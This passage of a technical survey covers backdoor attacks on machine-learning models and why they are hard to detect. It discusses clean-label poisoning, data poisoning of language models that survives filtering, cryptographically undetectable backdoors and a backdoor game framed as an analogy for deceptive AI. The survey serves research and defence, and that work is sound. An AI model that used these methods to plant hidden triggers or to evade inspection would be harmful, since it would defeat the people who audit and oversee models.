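A search on a finished model can find a trigger without revealing where it came from. A defender who also has the training data seems more able to tell. In the yellow-square example, only the data in route A contains false labels. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this advantage disappears if the attacker chooses the trigger carefully, and that nobody can detect a planted trigger in a training set without assuming something about the data or the attack.

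### The argument

A training set consists of inputs and labels, which don't record why a photo was included or whether someone edited it to create a trigger. A planted trigger can also look like a rare but ordinary feature. Khaddaj and colleagues showed this by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photos without changing the labels. Models trained on these photos were more likely to predict "cat" when someone added a hat to a photo of something else. Yet the altered photos all show cats, and cats in hats also appear in ordinary collections.

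Statisticians can recognise tampering if they know what untampered data looks like. If untampered measurements follow a bell curve around 0 with a spread of 1, ten values of 50 in a sample of a thousand don't belong. Photos follow no such known curve. Nobody knows how many cats should be wearing hats in an untampered collection, so nobody can tell from the photos alone whether there are too many. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detection without further assumptions is ill-defined.

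Suppose a cat lover uploads 500 real, unedited photos of cats in hats to a website. Now suppose instead that an attacker uploads the same photos to create a trigger. A company that collects its training data from the site gets identical files either way. Any program that checks for planted triggers using only those files must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

This doesn't show that the two cases are equally likely. If attackers were behind most such uploads, a program that always reported an attack would usually be right. But relying on that program requires another assumption, about how often attackers do this. "Ill-defined" is slightly too strong, because there is a fact about who uploaded the photos and why, even though it can't be determined from the files.

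The argument is also weaker for attacks that use false labels. Anyone who looked at route A's mislabelled photos together would suspect tampering, because careless labelling rarely produces ninety errors with the same mark and the same wrong label. Recognising the labels as wrong does assume we know what a dog looks like, but few people would dispute that assumption. The hat attack avoids this problem because it is a clean-label attack, meaning that the attacker leaves the labels correct.

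### Tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues' other demonstration involves no tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ordinary ImageNet model label the photo "tennis ball", and they write that this would be a backdoor attack under most definitions.

But a model that answers "tennis ball" for a photo containing one has named an object that is there. As with the toaster patch, the model has to pick the photo's main object. If a dog fills the picture and the ball lies in a corner, people will still call it a photo of a dog, so "tennis ball" is a mistake. If the ball covers half the dog, the correct label is as doubtful as it is for the half-images in Tao and colleagues' study. Even when the ball is small, the model has only misjudged which object matters most, and a model that could list several objects might name both and make no mistake.

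Khaddaj and colleagues also cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that adding deer antlers to CIFAR-10 photos makes models more likely to classify them as deer. This is a better example, because a frog with antlers is still a frog. But unlike a hat on a cat, antlers are a sensible clue, because many deer have them. The metal token in the hospital X-rays is closer to the hats, since it has nothing to do with pneumonia. The argument requires only that natural features like the token exist and that an attacker can imitate one, so it doesn't depend on the tennis ball.

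### What existing defences assume

If Khaddaj and colleagues are right, every working defence must rely on an assumption. They find four kinds of assumption in existing defences, and a case where each one fails.

Many defences examine a network trained on the suspect data and assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in its internal representation, as the planted triggers in CodeBERT did. Qi et al. (2023), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed attacks to avoid this separation. The attacks got past such defences while keeping a high success rate and almost the same accuracy on ordinary inputs.

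A defender can instead assume that the trigger has a certain form, for example that it changes the photo only slightly. A hat used as a trigger doesn't fit that assumption, because it is large and easy to see, but it doesn't look suspicious either.

A defence by Jin and colleagues assumes that poisoned examples don't help a model with clean ones. This is reasonable when the labels are false, since a cat labelled "dog" doesn't help a model recognise dogs. But the assumption can fail when the labels are correct, because a cat in a hat labelled "cat" can still help a model recognise cats.

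Levine and Feizi's defence trains separate models on different parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, without trying to detect poisoned examples. If an attacker alters ten photos, at most ten models change their votes, so a label that leads by more than twenty votes is safe whatever the trigger is. The method works well only if each model can learn from its small part of the data, so the useful features have to be common. Khaddaj and colleagues object that many are rare. For example, if the defence divides a collection with 20 photos of one dog breed into 250 parts, at least 230 of the models train on no photos of that breed. In practice, the guarantee covers only a small number of poisoned examples unless the defender accepts much lower accuracy.

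The hats are planted triggers, but they are as hard to distinguish from legitimate features as natural triggers are. Chen and colleagues' view that natural triggers are harder to notice than planted ones is fair for crude attacks, but it doesn't hold for the hats.

### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether it contains a yellow square. The support of a feature $\phi$, written $\Phi(S)$, is the set of examples in the training set $S$ that have the feature. A feature is strong if adding one more example that has it changes the trained model a lot.

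To measure the change, they use the margin $f(z; S')$ of a model trained on a subset $S'$ of the data. This is the score that the model gives to the recorded label of example $z$, minus the highest score it gives to any other label. A positive margin means that the model's answer matches the recorded label. For a poisoned photo with a false label, the recorded label is the attacker's, so a positive margin means that the attack works. The output function $g_\phi(k)$ is the average margin on examples with the feature when the model has trained on exactly $k$ others that have it:

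$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \Phi(S)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z; S') \,\big|\, |\Phi(S')| = k,\ z \notin S'\big]\Big]$$

The strength at $k$ is the gain from one more example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Suppose the average margin for the yellow square in route A is −4 with no marked photos in training, 0 with 10, 3 with 20, and 5 with 50 or more. The first ten marked photos add 0.4 each on average, the next ten 0.3 each, and the thirty after that about 0.07 each. Beyond 50, more marked photos add nothing, so the strength is zero. By contrast, "sky" or "grass" is a weak feature because one more photo containing it hardly changes the model.

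Khaddaj and colleagues justify their assumption by the success of the attack. The trigger should fail without poisoned photos and work with all $p$ of them, so $g_\phi(p) - g_\phi(0)$ must be large. This difference is the sum of the strengths at every $k$ from 0 to $p-1$. In the example, the margin rises by 9 over 100 photos, so the strength must be at least 0.09 somewhere. But the method measures strength only near one value of $k$, usually $p/2$. In the example this is 50, where the strength is zero even though the trigger works.

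To examine strength in practice, they put a small red square on 500 random CIFAR-10 training photos (1% of the set) and changed their labels to a single class. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the training set. Each half contained about 250 marked photos, rarely fewer than 220 or more than 280, so comparing the models shows the effect of adding a few more. The margin on marked photos rose with the number of marked photos in training, while the margin on unmarked photos stayed flat.

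### Finding a group of photos that reinforce each other

A defender doesn't know which feature to measure. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore use datamodels, an existing method that estimates how much each training example affects the model's output on every other example. It gives each pair a weight $w_{z,i}$, so that adding up the weights of the examples in a training subset approximates the margin on $z$:

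$$\mathbb{E}[f(z; S')] \approx \sum_{i \in S'} w_{z,i}$$

The 100,000 models provide the data for fitting these weights. For a feature with $p$ supporting examples in a collection of $n$, the strength near the middle of the range is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in \Phi(S)}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i \in \Phi(S)} w_{z,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i \notin \Phi(S)} w_{z,i}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the average effect of the feature's photos on one another, and the second is the average effect of all other photos on them. If the photos with a yellow square raise each other's margins by 0.05 on average and the other photos raise them by 0.001, the estimated strength is 0.049. To detect a backdoor, a defender then searches for the group of $p$ photos with the highest estimated strength.

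Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group is exactly the set of poisoned photos if the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same amount of support by more than

$$2pC\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,n^{1/4}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the average squared error of the datamodels, and $C$ is a constant. The paper gives no value for $C$, so a defender can't check in advance whether the guarantee applies.

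The guarantee also doesn't cover the program they ran. The exact search requires the number of poisoned photos, which a defender doesn't know, and even a simplified version took a commercial solver several days. Their program instead tries ten group sizes between 10 and 5,120. For each size, it starts from 1,000 random groups and swaps photos in and out as long as this improves the total. Photos that often end up in the final groups get high scores. The defender then deletes the top-scoring 10% of the collection and trains a new model on the rest.

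They tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, four with false labels and four clean-label, each of which poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the photos. The triggers worked between 15.66% and 99.21% of the time before the defence and between 0.77% and 3.56% afterwards. Accuracy on ordinary photos fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. When an attacker has poisoned 750 of the 50,000 photos, deleting 5,000 also removes at least 4,250 good ones.

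Jin and colleagues' defence did slightly better than Khaddaj and colleagues' method against six of the eight attacks, and it reduced accuracy less in all eight. Two of those six were clean-label attacks, so such attacks don't always violate its assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues' method was clearly better against the other two, which were clean-label attacks with a plain trigger and no adversarial noise. In the harder of these, the trigger worked 26.07% of the time after Jin's defence and 3.42% of the time after Khaddaj's.

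In one attack, the trigger worked 96.38% of the time but was not strong in the sense of the definition. With 5% of the photos poisoned, a random half of the collection contained about 1,250 marked photos. This was far more than the attack needed, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. A random poisoned photo ranked above a random clean one by estimated strength only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on random 30% subsets instead of halves raised this to 99.34%.

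Khaddaj and colleagues found the problem because they knew which photos they had poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which result to believe. Each attempt would require training another large set of models, and even with small networks and tiny photos, training 100,000 of them took about a day on 16 graphics processors.

### When the strongest feature is natural

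The method has no step for deciding whether anyone has tampered with the data. On a clean collection, the defender would still delete the top-scoring 10%, which would probably include the photos behind the strongest natural features. In route B, these might be the shelter dogs with yellow tags. Deleting them would remove a trigger that an attacker could use, but it would also remove some good photos. The deleted photos might instead be the only ones of a rare dog breed, which Khaddaj and colleagues give as an example of a strong feature because each new photo quickly improves accuracy on that breed. Deleting those would make the model worse without making it safer.

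All eight test collections contained poison, so the results don't show how much damage the method does to a clean collection. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, criticise almost all published defences for the same omission.

Khaddaj and colleagues reply that if a natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger itself, so there is no reason for a defence to pick out the planted one instead. This is a good answer if the aim is to get a safe model, but not if it is to catch a dishonest supplier.

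Planted and natural examples can even support the same feature. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), the trigger was a pair of sunglasses. It worked 26.21% of the time on a model trained without any trigger photos, apparently because some photos in the target class already showed similar eyeglasses. Adding 23 trigger photos raised the rate to 61.54%. The researchers then removed the 34 photos in the target class that most strongly showed the trigger's features, and the rate fell to 5.98%. Because only 23 photos had been planted, at least 11 of those 34 were natural, and removing natural ones along with planted ones brought the rate well below the original 26.21%. Removing 34 random photos from the class didn't help.

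The training examples behind a trigger are easier to trace once someone has seen the trigger work. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect retrieval of the poisoned photos behind a triggered test photo when 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports similar success for language models trained on 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, when the search started from a prompt that produced the unwanted behaviour. Both methods look for the training examples that drove a particular output, so they should also find the tagged dogs in route B. Someone would still have to look at the photos to tell the two routes apart. False labels would point to tampering, but a group of correctly labelled cats in hats would not settle whether anyone had planted them.

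### Records, clean samples and earlier copies

Defenders usually have more than the photos themselves. They may know who supplied each photo, have a small sample they trust, or keep an earlier copy of the collection. This doesn't contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, because using such information requires further assumptions: that the records are accurate, that the trusted sample is clean, and that the earlier copy predates the attack. But these assumptions are much easier to check than a claim about what all natural photos look like. For example, a company can ask a supplier for the original files.

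An earlier copy of the dataset is especially useful if an attacker altered existing photos. If 200 photos of cats have been edited since last year to add hats, the defender has strong evidence of tampering. For newly added photos of cats in hats, the comparison shows only that they are new.

A trusted sample can help a defender who already suspects a particular feature. Suppose 1% of the cats in the training set wear hats, but none of 1,000 trusted cat photos shows one. If the true rate were 1%, a sample with no hats would occur only about once in 23,000 tries. A defender with no particular feature in mind, who compares the two collections on thousands of features, will find many differences, some due to chance and others to something harmless, such as a photo supplier in another country.

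Pichler and colleagues proved that a trusted sample can't make a detector work against every possible attack. In their model, clean examples follow a distribution $P_0$, and the attacker replaces a fraction of them with examples from another distribution $P_b$. They give the detector the whole training set and the exact distribution $P_0$, which is more than any clean sample could provide. If the number of possible inputs is infinite, for every such detector there is some clean distribution and some attack for which the detector does no better than a coin toss.

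For a finite number of possible inputs $|\mathcal{X}|$, they calculate how many training examples $N$ a detector needs. When $|\mathcal{X}|$ is large, the bound is approximately

$$N \ge \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}| \log\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and $\beta$ is how much $P_0$ and $P_b$ may overlap. The square root comes from the same mathematics as shared birthdays. Suppose all inputs are equally likely in clean data, and the attacker draws only from a secret thousandth of them. Each poisoned example looks perfectly normal by itself. Only an unusual number of repeats would expose the attack, and repeats become likely only when the number of examples approaches the square root of the number of possibilities. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, a detector for CIFAR-10 would need more than $10^{3697}$ photos.

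Detection on real photos may still be possible despite this figure. The figure counts every possible arrangement of pixels, nearly all of which look like noise, and the detector must handle any clean distribution and any attack. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can work in specific scenarios. Their theorem rules out a universal detector, one that needs no assumptions about the attacker.

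In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested defenders who know almost everything about an attack on language models. They told one model to answer ordinary requests briefly and to feel positive about a target such as the United Kingdom. They deleted every answer that mentioned or hinted at the target, then trained other models on the rest. When asked about their favourites, these models often named the target or something closely related to it. The attack survived 11 defences that worked on the data, including one where a language model that knew the target and the method judged every example, and another where a language model reworded every answer. Comparing word frequencies with those in a clean version of the dataset didn't stop it either.

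The same method can plant a trigger. A follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, describes a model that became more favourable to Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, though the researchers couldn't produce the reverse effect. They also say they can't point to the poison in the data, even when they know the target. This is a harder case than the hats, which anyone can see once they know the trigger. It also doesn't fit the strongest-feature method, which looks for a limited group of examples that share a feature.

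However, these attackers had far more control than the usual 1% budget allows. Unless otherwise stated, the biased model wrote every training example, and the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples. It also varied greatly between models, and with Reagan as the target the success rate was 6% on one and 96% on another. A record of which model wrote the answers, and with what instructions, would have exposed the attack immediately. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such records with checks of the whole dataset and audits of the trained model. Their own audits sometimes detected the attack, though less reliably when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

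The theorem by Pichler and colleagues also covers inspections of the trained model. If an attacker changes only the data and the developer then trains a model in the standard way, the model can't contain evidence of tampering that was absent from the data. The success of some audits is consistent with this, because the evidence can be much easier to find in the model than in the data. Asking a model for its favourite country, for example, is simpler than working out the effect of 52,000 short answers. The theorem's indistinguishability argument doesn't apply to upload logs and edit histories, because nobody can calculate them from the training examples. It also doesn't cover attackers who leave the data alone and change the training software or the weights, including those who hide a backdoor in the weights by cryptographic means.

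## Backdoors that only a planter can create

The strongest case for a real boundary comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells this service to applicants. The paper shows how to build such a backdoor so that the bank can't find it by testing, however long it tries.

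### A signature hidden in the input

They begin with a simpler backdoor that has a flaw. The planter divides the numbers in the input into $n$ groups and picks a secret bit for each group. An input passes the check if, in every group, the count of non-negative numbers is odd when the secret bit is 1 and even when it is 0. An ordinary input passes with probability $2^{-n}$, or about one in $10^{30}$ for $n = 100$. Yet the planter can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. When an input passes, an added part of the network overrides the normal answer with one the planter chose.

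The flaw is that the network has to contain the secret bits, so anyone who reads the weights can use the backdoor too. Someone who has collected enough triggered inputs can also use it.

A digital signature removes this flaw. It proves who wrote a message, and phones use it to confirm that a software update comes from the manufacturer. The author creates two linked keys, a private signing key and a public verification key. They use the signing key to compute the signature, a string of bits that fits one particular message. Anyone with the verification key can check the fit, but that key doesn't help them produce a signature for a new message, even if they have seen many signed messages.

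Goldwasser and colleagues split the model's input into the main content $w$, one bit $y$ for the desired answer, and $n$ bits $\sigma$ with room for a signature. If $h$ is the original model, the backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To get a loan approved, the planter leaves $w$ unchanged, sets $y$ to the value that means approval, signs the pair and writes the signature into $\sigma$. This changes at most $n + 1$ positions. The network contains only the verification key, so someone who copies every weight learns how to check a signature but not how to make one. To find any input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ, that person would have to forge a signature. Nobody has proved that forgery is impossible, but the security rests, like that of much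 of modern cryptography, on the assumption that some calculations are easy to do and practically impossible to reverse.

This backdoor is black-box undetectable: someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers can't tell the model from the original. It is also non-replicable, because seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Further training may not remove it, because ordinary inputs never pass the check, so in most versions training gets no signal to adjust the weights that perform it.

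An inspector who reads the weights may still notice the circuit that checks signatures. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, consider it easy to find. The inspector would then know that the model contains a signature check, but would not have the key needed to pass it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version of this backdoor for image classification. Its main drawback is the computing time that the signature check adds.

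### A secret pattern in random numbers

White-box undetectability is a stricter standard. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, the inspector now sees every weight and the training data as well. Goldwasser and colleagues meet this standard for a few simple kinds of network. One of them classifies an input $x$ by the sign of a weighted sum of cosines:

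$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

Training sets only the weights $w_i$. $g_i$ and $b_i$ come from a random number generator and stay fixed. To compute $\langle g_i, x\rangle$, the model multiplies each input value by the matching value of $g_i$ and adds the results.

The planter picks a secret pattern $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus some number of full turns that make no difference. This reverses the sign of every cosine, so their sum also changes sign and the model gives the opposite answer.

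Each number on its own looks like an ordinary random draw. An inspector who doesn't know $k$ would have to solve a problem about grids in high-dimensional space to notice the pattern, and cryptographers believe that problem is hard even for quantum computers. The planter can run the agreed training program on the agreed data and needs to tamper only with the random number generator.

However, this backdoor is easy to copy because the trigger is the same for every input. Anyone who has an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get $k$.

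### Four contrasts with natural adversarial examples

Goldwasser and colleagues name four differences between their backdoors and natural adversarial examples. A planter can add a backdoor even if honest training would produce a model with no adversarial examples. Using the backdoor requires a secret key, whereas anyone can exploit a natural adversarial example. The planter can insert the backdoor by tampering only with the randomness used in training. Triggering the backdoor takes a much smaller change to the input than a natural adversarial example does. Their two constructions support these claims to different degrees.

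| | Signature check | Secret pattern in random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Works on | Any classifier | Networks with one layer of random cosine features |
| Hidden from someone who can only query the model | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden from someone who reads the weights | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Still secret after others see triggered inputs | Yes | No |
| Needs tampering only with random numbers | No | Yes |

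The signature check is good support for the claims about honest training and the secret key. If the original model had no adversarial examples, the backdoored model would have one for every input, and only the key holder could produce them. Anyone can still exploit any ordinary weaknesses the original model has, but the signatures don't help them do so.

The random-number construction is a weaker example of a backdoor that only a planter can create. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that Goldwasser and colleagues never analysed whether people without the key could find equally strong adversarial examples. In the cosine network, they can find even stronger ones than the planter can. This also undermines the claim about honest training in this case, because clean networks of this type must have the same weakness. Otherwise,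 a search program that regularly found such examples in backdoored networks could be used to tell them apart from clean ones, which the proof of undetectability rules out.

Goldwasser and colleagues compare how the size of the change grows with the number of input values, $d$. They put it at about $d^{\epsilon}$ for a planted trigger, where $\epsilon$ can be any small positive number, and about $\sqrt{d}$ for a natural adversarial example. With a million values and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 4 compared with 1,000.

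Neither figure is a realistic size. In the proof, the secret occupies about $d^{\epsilon}$ positions, and a secret confined to four probably wouldn't be safe. For the simple backdoor with groups, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest 2,048 positions. If each position holds a 0 or a 1, changing all 2,048 gives a total length of about 45. The figure of $\sqrt{d}$ is an upper limit, with an unstated constant, from a theorem about how far random points lie from the nearest boundary between classes. The universal patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. For an input of a million values scaled from 0 to 1, that is a length of at most 39. For inputs of this size, the natural change is slightly smaller than the planted one, though a planter could shrink theirs by storing the signature in the last digits of each number. The planted change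 is certain to be smaller only as inputs grow very large.

Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor that gives the planter a provable advantage in causing a different kind of failure, in which a large change to the input leaves the output almost the same. The trigger is a secret pattern added to the input. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, a network gave an altered picture of an ankle boot nearly the same internal representation as the original, although its representations of two different ankle boots clearly differed. The network's first layer compresses the input with fixed random numbers, which the planter chooses so that the secret pattern nearly vanishes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find, in a reasonable time, any pair of inputs that differ as much and produce such similar outputs. The proof requires that fixed first layer, whole-number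 inputs, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could reliably tell these backdoored networks from honest ones if the first layer compresses strongly enough. Since the two kinds of network are almost the same statistically, nearly every honest network of this type must also contain a backdoor pattern. Nobody knows or can work out the pattern in an honest network, so the planter's only advantage is knowing the one in theirs.

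### Spare capacity

Planters who poison training data depend on the model having room to learn something extra. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, measure this room as memorisation capacity. For a given type of model, this is the largest number of groups of inputs, all outside normal use, that can be labelled in any combination without causing errors on normal inputs. Each combination may need a different model of that type. They prove that, when only groups the permitted triggers can produce are counted, an attack with mislabelled examples can succeed if the capacity is at least one and can't if it is zero. The proof assumes two classes and a learner that fits its training data as well as possible.

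If a classifier adds up weighted pixel values and one corner pixel is black in every training photo, the weight of that pixel affects no normal photo, because black counts as zero. A poisoner can add mislabeled photos with that pixel lit, and training will set the weight to fit them. In general, if inputs have $d$ values but normal data vary in only $s$ directions, the capacity of such a classifier is at least $d - s$. With 1,000 values and 50 directions, the model could learn 950 separate triggers.

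Some learning problems have no spare capacity. If normal inputs fill a region without gaps, and the classifier can only divide it with a flat boundary, any shift of the boundary changes the classification of some normal inputs. A poisoner then can't plant a trigger without making the model less accurate on normal data.

This separates the corner pixel from a shortcut like the yellow collar tag, which does occur in normal photos. Nothing in clean data would lead training to give the corner pixel a large weight. But the separation is incomplete, because a bright enough pixel could also change a clean model's answer if that weight happened to start at a nonzero value. Manoj and Blum themselves remark that one can see backdoor attacks as exploiting spurious or non-robust features. High capacity also shows only that someone could plant a backdoor, and large neural networks probably have plenty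 of excess capacity.

Manoj and Blum found that when $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, a planter can usually use a randomly chosen pattern as the trigger, without knowing what the normal data look like. Someone who searches a clean model is limited to triggers the model already has.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) make that freedom a requirement in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. They define backdoors through a game designed partly as an analogy for deceptive AI models. The game uses functions that output 0 or 1, and the trigger is one complete input, not a patch that works on many inputs.

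1. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ and the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that ordinary inputs come from.
2. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ fixes the trigger $x^{*}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^{*}$ of the same type. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^{*}$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\eta$ of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^{*}$ with $x^{*}$, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

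If attackers could choose the trigger, they would always win. As ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains, an attacker would take two functions that agree on most inputs and choose as the trigger an input on which the functions differ. Either function could be the original, so the defender could only guess.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose the attacker saw $x^{*}$ before choosing $f$, and that each available function outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker could use the function that outputs 1 on $x^{*}$ as the original, and one that outputs 1 on some other random input as the backdoored version. The two functions would differ on $x^{*}$ only because the attacker removed a peculiarity that the original already had there. Whether given the original or the backdoored function, the defender would almost always see a function with a single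 1 in a random place and an input on which it outputs 0, so again they could only guess.

Drawing the trigger after $f$ is fixed prevents this. If $f$ has a weak spot that covers one ordinary input in a million, the draw lands on it only once in a million games. The attacker therefore needs a method that can create a new response at almost any input. Searching for natural backdoors can't do this. Someone who searches a clean review model may discover that it reacts to "tomatoes", but they can't make it react to a word that somebody else draws from a dictionary.

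With unlimited computing time, the defender can win reliably if and only if $\eta$ is small compared with $1/\text{VC}$. The VC dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and for neural networks it is roughly similar to the number of weights. The defender trains new functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers, has them vote on the given input, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. Most of the samples contain no altered inputs, so the new functions resemble the original. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker may alter one input in a million. The proof then uses samples of about 200,000 inputs each, and with enough votes the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

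That strategy can take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a program can learn quickly. For some classes, defence is easier than learning. A decision tree, for instance, uses a series of yes-or-no questions about the input to reach its output. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series to single them out. If every input is equally likely, fewer than one input in a million requires 30 or more questions in a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints. The defender can therefore count the questions and flag any input that requires too many.

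If certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast defence exists against backdoors in general programs of reasonable size. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random, reverses its answer only on the trigger input $x^{*}$, and scrambles the program to hide the exception. Even given both the program and the trigger, a fast defence can do hardly better than guess whether the program has a backdoor.

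### Access to the trigger

All these results concern who can create or find a trigger, not whether planted failures look different from natural ones. A wrongly approved loan looks the same whether the applicant bought a signature or found an adversarial example. But anyone with a copy of the model and a search program could find the adversarial example, while only the key holder could produce the signature. A bank that searched its model thoroughly and repaired everything it found would still be exposed to the key holder.

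Most backdoors that researchers study don't have this property. Eggen and colleagues note that the literature deals mainly with poisoned datasets. Gu and colleagues' yellow square needs no key, and anyone who sees one marked stop sign can copy it. In TrojAI's traffic-sign models, ordinary searches sometimes recovered the planted trigger from the finished network. Some planted triggers without a key, such as WaNet's warping, are also rare in clean models, but there is no proof that a better search wouldn't find natural ones. The cryptographic boundary therefore separates planted backdoors that have a key from ordinary trojans, which have none, and from natural backdoors.

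The keyed constructions are also still far from everyday models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Another method scrambles whole networks and in theory also works for language models, but it remains impractical. Eggen and colleagues describe work by Draguns and colleagues on language models with a backdoor that nobody without the key can trigger in a reasonable time, even with access to the weights. However, an inspector may be able to tell that the backdoor is there.

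Eggen and colleagues tried to bring white-box undetectability to standard image classifiers. They found a direction in a trained network's internal representation that separates two classes, strengthened it by altering the weights of one layer, and computed a change to input photos that pushes them along that direction. The attack worked consistently and barely affected ordinary accuracy, but its undetectability is a conjecture. Their conclusion that trained networks already contain backdoors, which an attacker only has to identify, overstates the result, because they also changed the weights. The result does suggest that a planter can strengthen a natural weakness into a backdoor that is partly natural and partly planted.

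## Whether classifying by attacker hides what the cases share

A security team that finds a weakness in a model usually has to file it under some heading, and the heading affects who deals with it and what they check next. In AI security, most headings describe an attack. One can argue that this hides natural backdoors:

1. Standard taxonomies sort failures by who attacks, with what access and at which stage.
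2. A natural backdoor has no attacker until someone exploits it.
3. It therefore falls outside the taxonomy, or its instances end up under separate headings such as bias, evasion and backdoor.
4. Organisations plan their audits from these taxonomies.
5. Their audits therefore look for tampering and miss weaknesses that are just as dangerous.

*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) makes an older, more general form of the complaint. It criticises the word "misuse" in a 1994 list of computer risks because the word implies a deliberate act and so leaves out failures caused by oversights. This is a little unfair to the list, which has separate entries for design flaws, program bugs and inadvertent mistakes. A taxonomy can have an entry for attackers without leaving out accidents, so the argument has to be checked against particular taxonomies.

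### Two taxonomies

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They cover only attacks, so a natural backdoor falls outside their scheme until someone exploits it. It then belongs under evasion, where they discuss universal perturbations and mention a "trigger object" that seems innocuous to people but makes a model misclassify an image. Under backdoor poisoning, they cite Khaddaj and colleagues' result that planted triggers can't be distinguished from natural features without further assumptions, but they treat it as a point about defences and don't use it to connect backdoor poisoning with evasion.

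Keeping the headings separate can lead a team to miss a useful method, because each heading has its own list of defences. Suppose a team finds a sticker that makes a clean classifier answer "dog". The evasion list includes adversarial training, randomised smoothing (adding noise to the input and taking the most common answer) and formal verification, which tries to prove that no permitted change alters the answer. These methods mostly guard against changes smaller than a sticker. Trigger inversion, which could find other stickers that work, is listed under backdoor poisoning.

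*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, lists 11 intentional failures, which involve an active adversary, and six unintentional ones. The yellow square could appear under at least four of its headings. Route A is a "poisoning attack" if an outsider altered the photos, but "Backdoor ML" if the company that trained the model altered them. Route B is closest to "distributional shifts", where a system fails in conditions unlike those it was tested in. It becomes a "perturbation attack" once someone pastes a square onto a cat photo to deceive the model. Route C is a perturbation attack from the start.

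Despite its name, the category "natural adversarial examples", one of the six unintentional failures, does not fit natural backdoors. It covers unaltered inputs that a model gets wrong, which testers find by looking for especially difficult cases. Each mistake involves one input, such as a photo, with no trigger that anyone could reuse on another.

The third step therefore holds for both documents, and the fourth has some support. Microsoft changed its software development process to use the taxonomy, and its security staff use it to classify newly reported vulnerabilities.

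The last step is much weaker. Siva Kumar and colleagues deliberately put both kinds of failure in one document, and an auditor who worked through all 17 entries would test for accidents as well as attacks. NIST's omission is a stated limit on scope, so an organisation that used only this taxonomy to check a model's safety would be misusing it. Neither document describes an audit that missed a natural backdoor because of the headings.

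In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that natural trojans are "blurring the line" between a flawed model and an attacked one. The programme aimed to detect deliberate changes, but some of its methods turned out to help find and fix ordinary safety flaws too.

### What depends on origin

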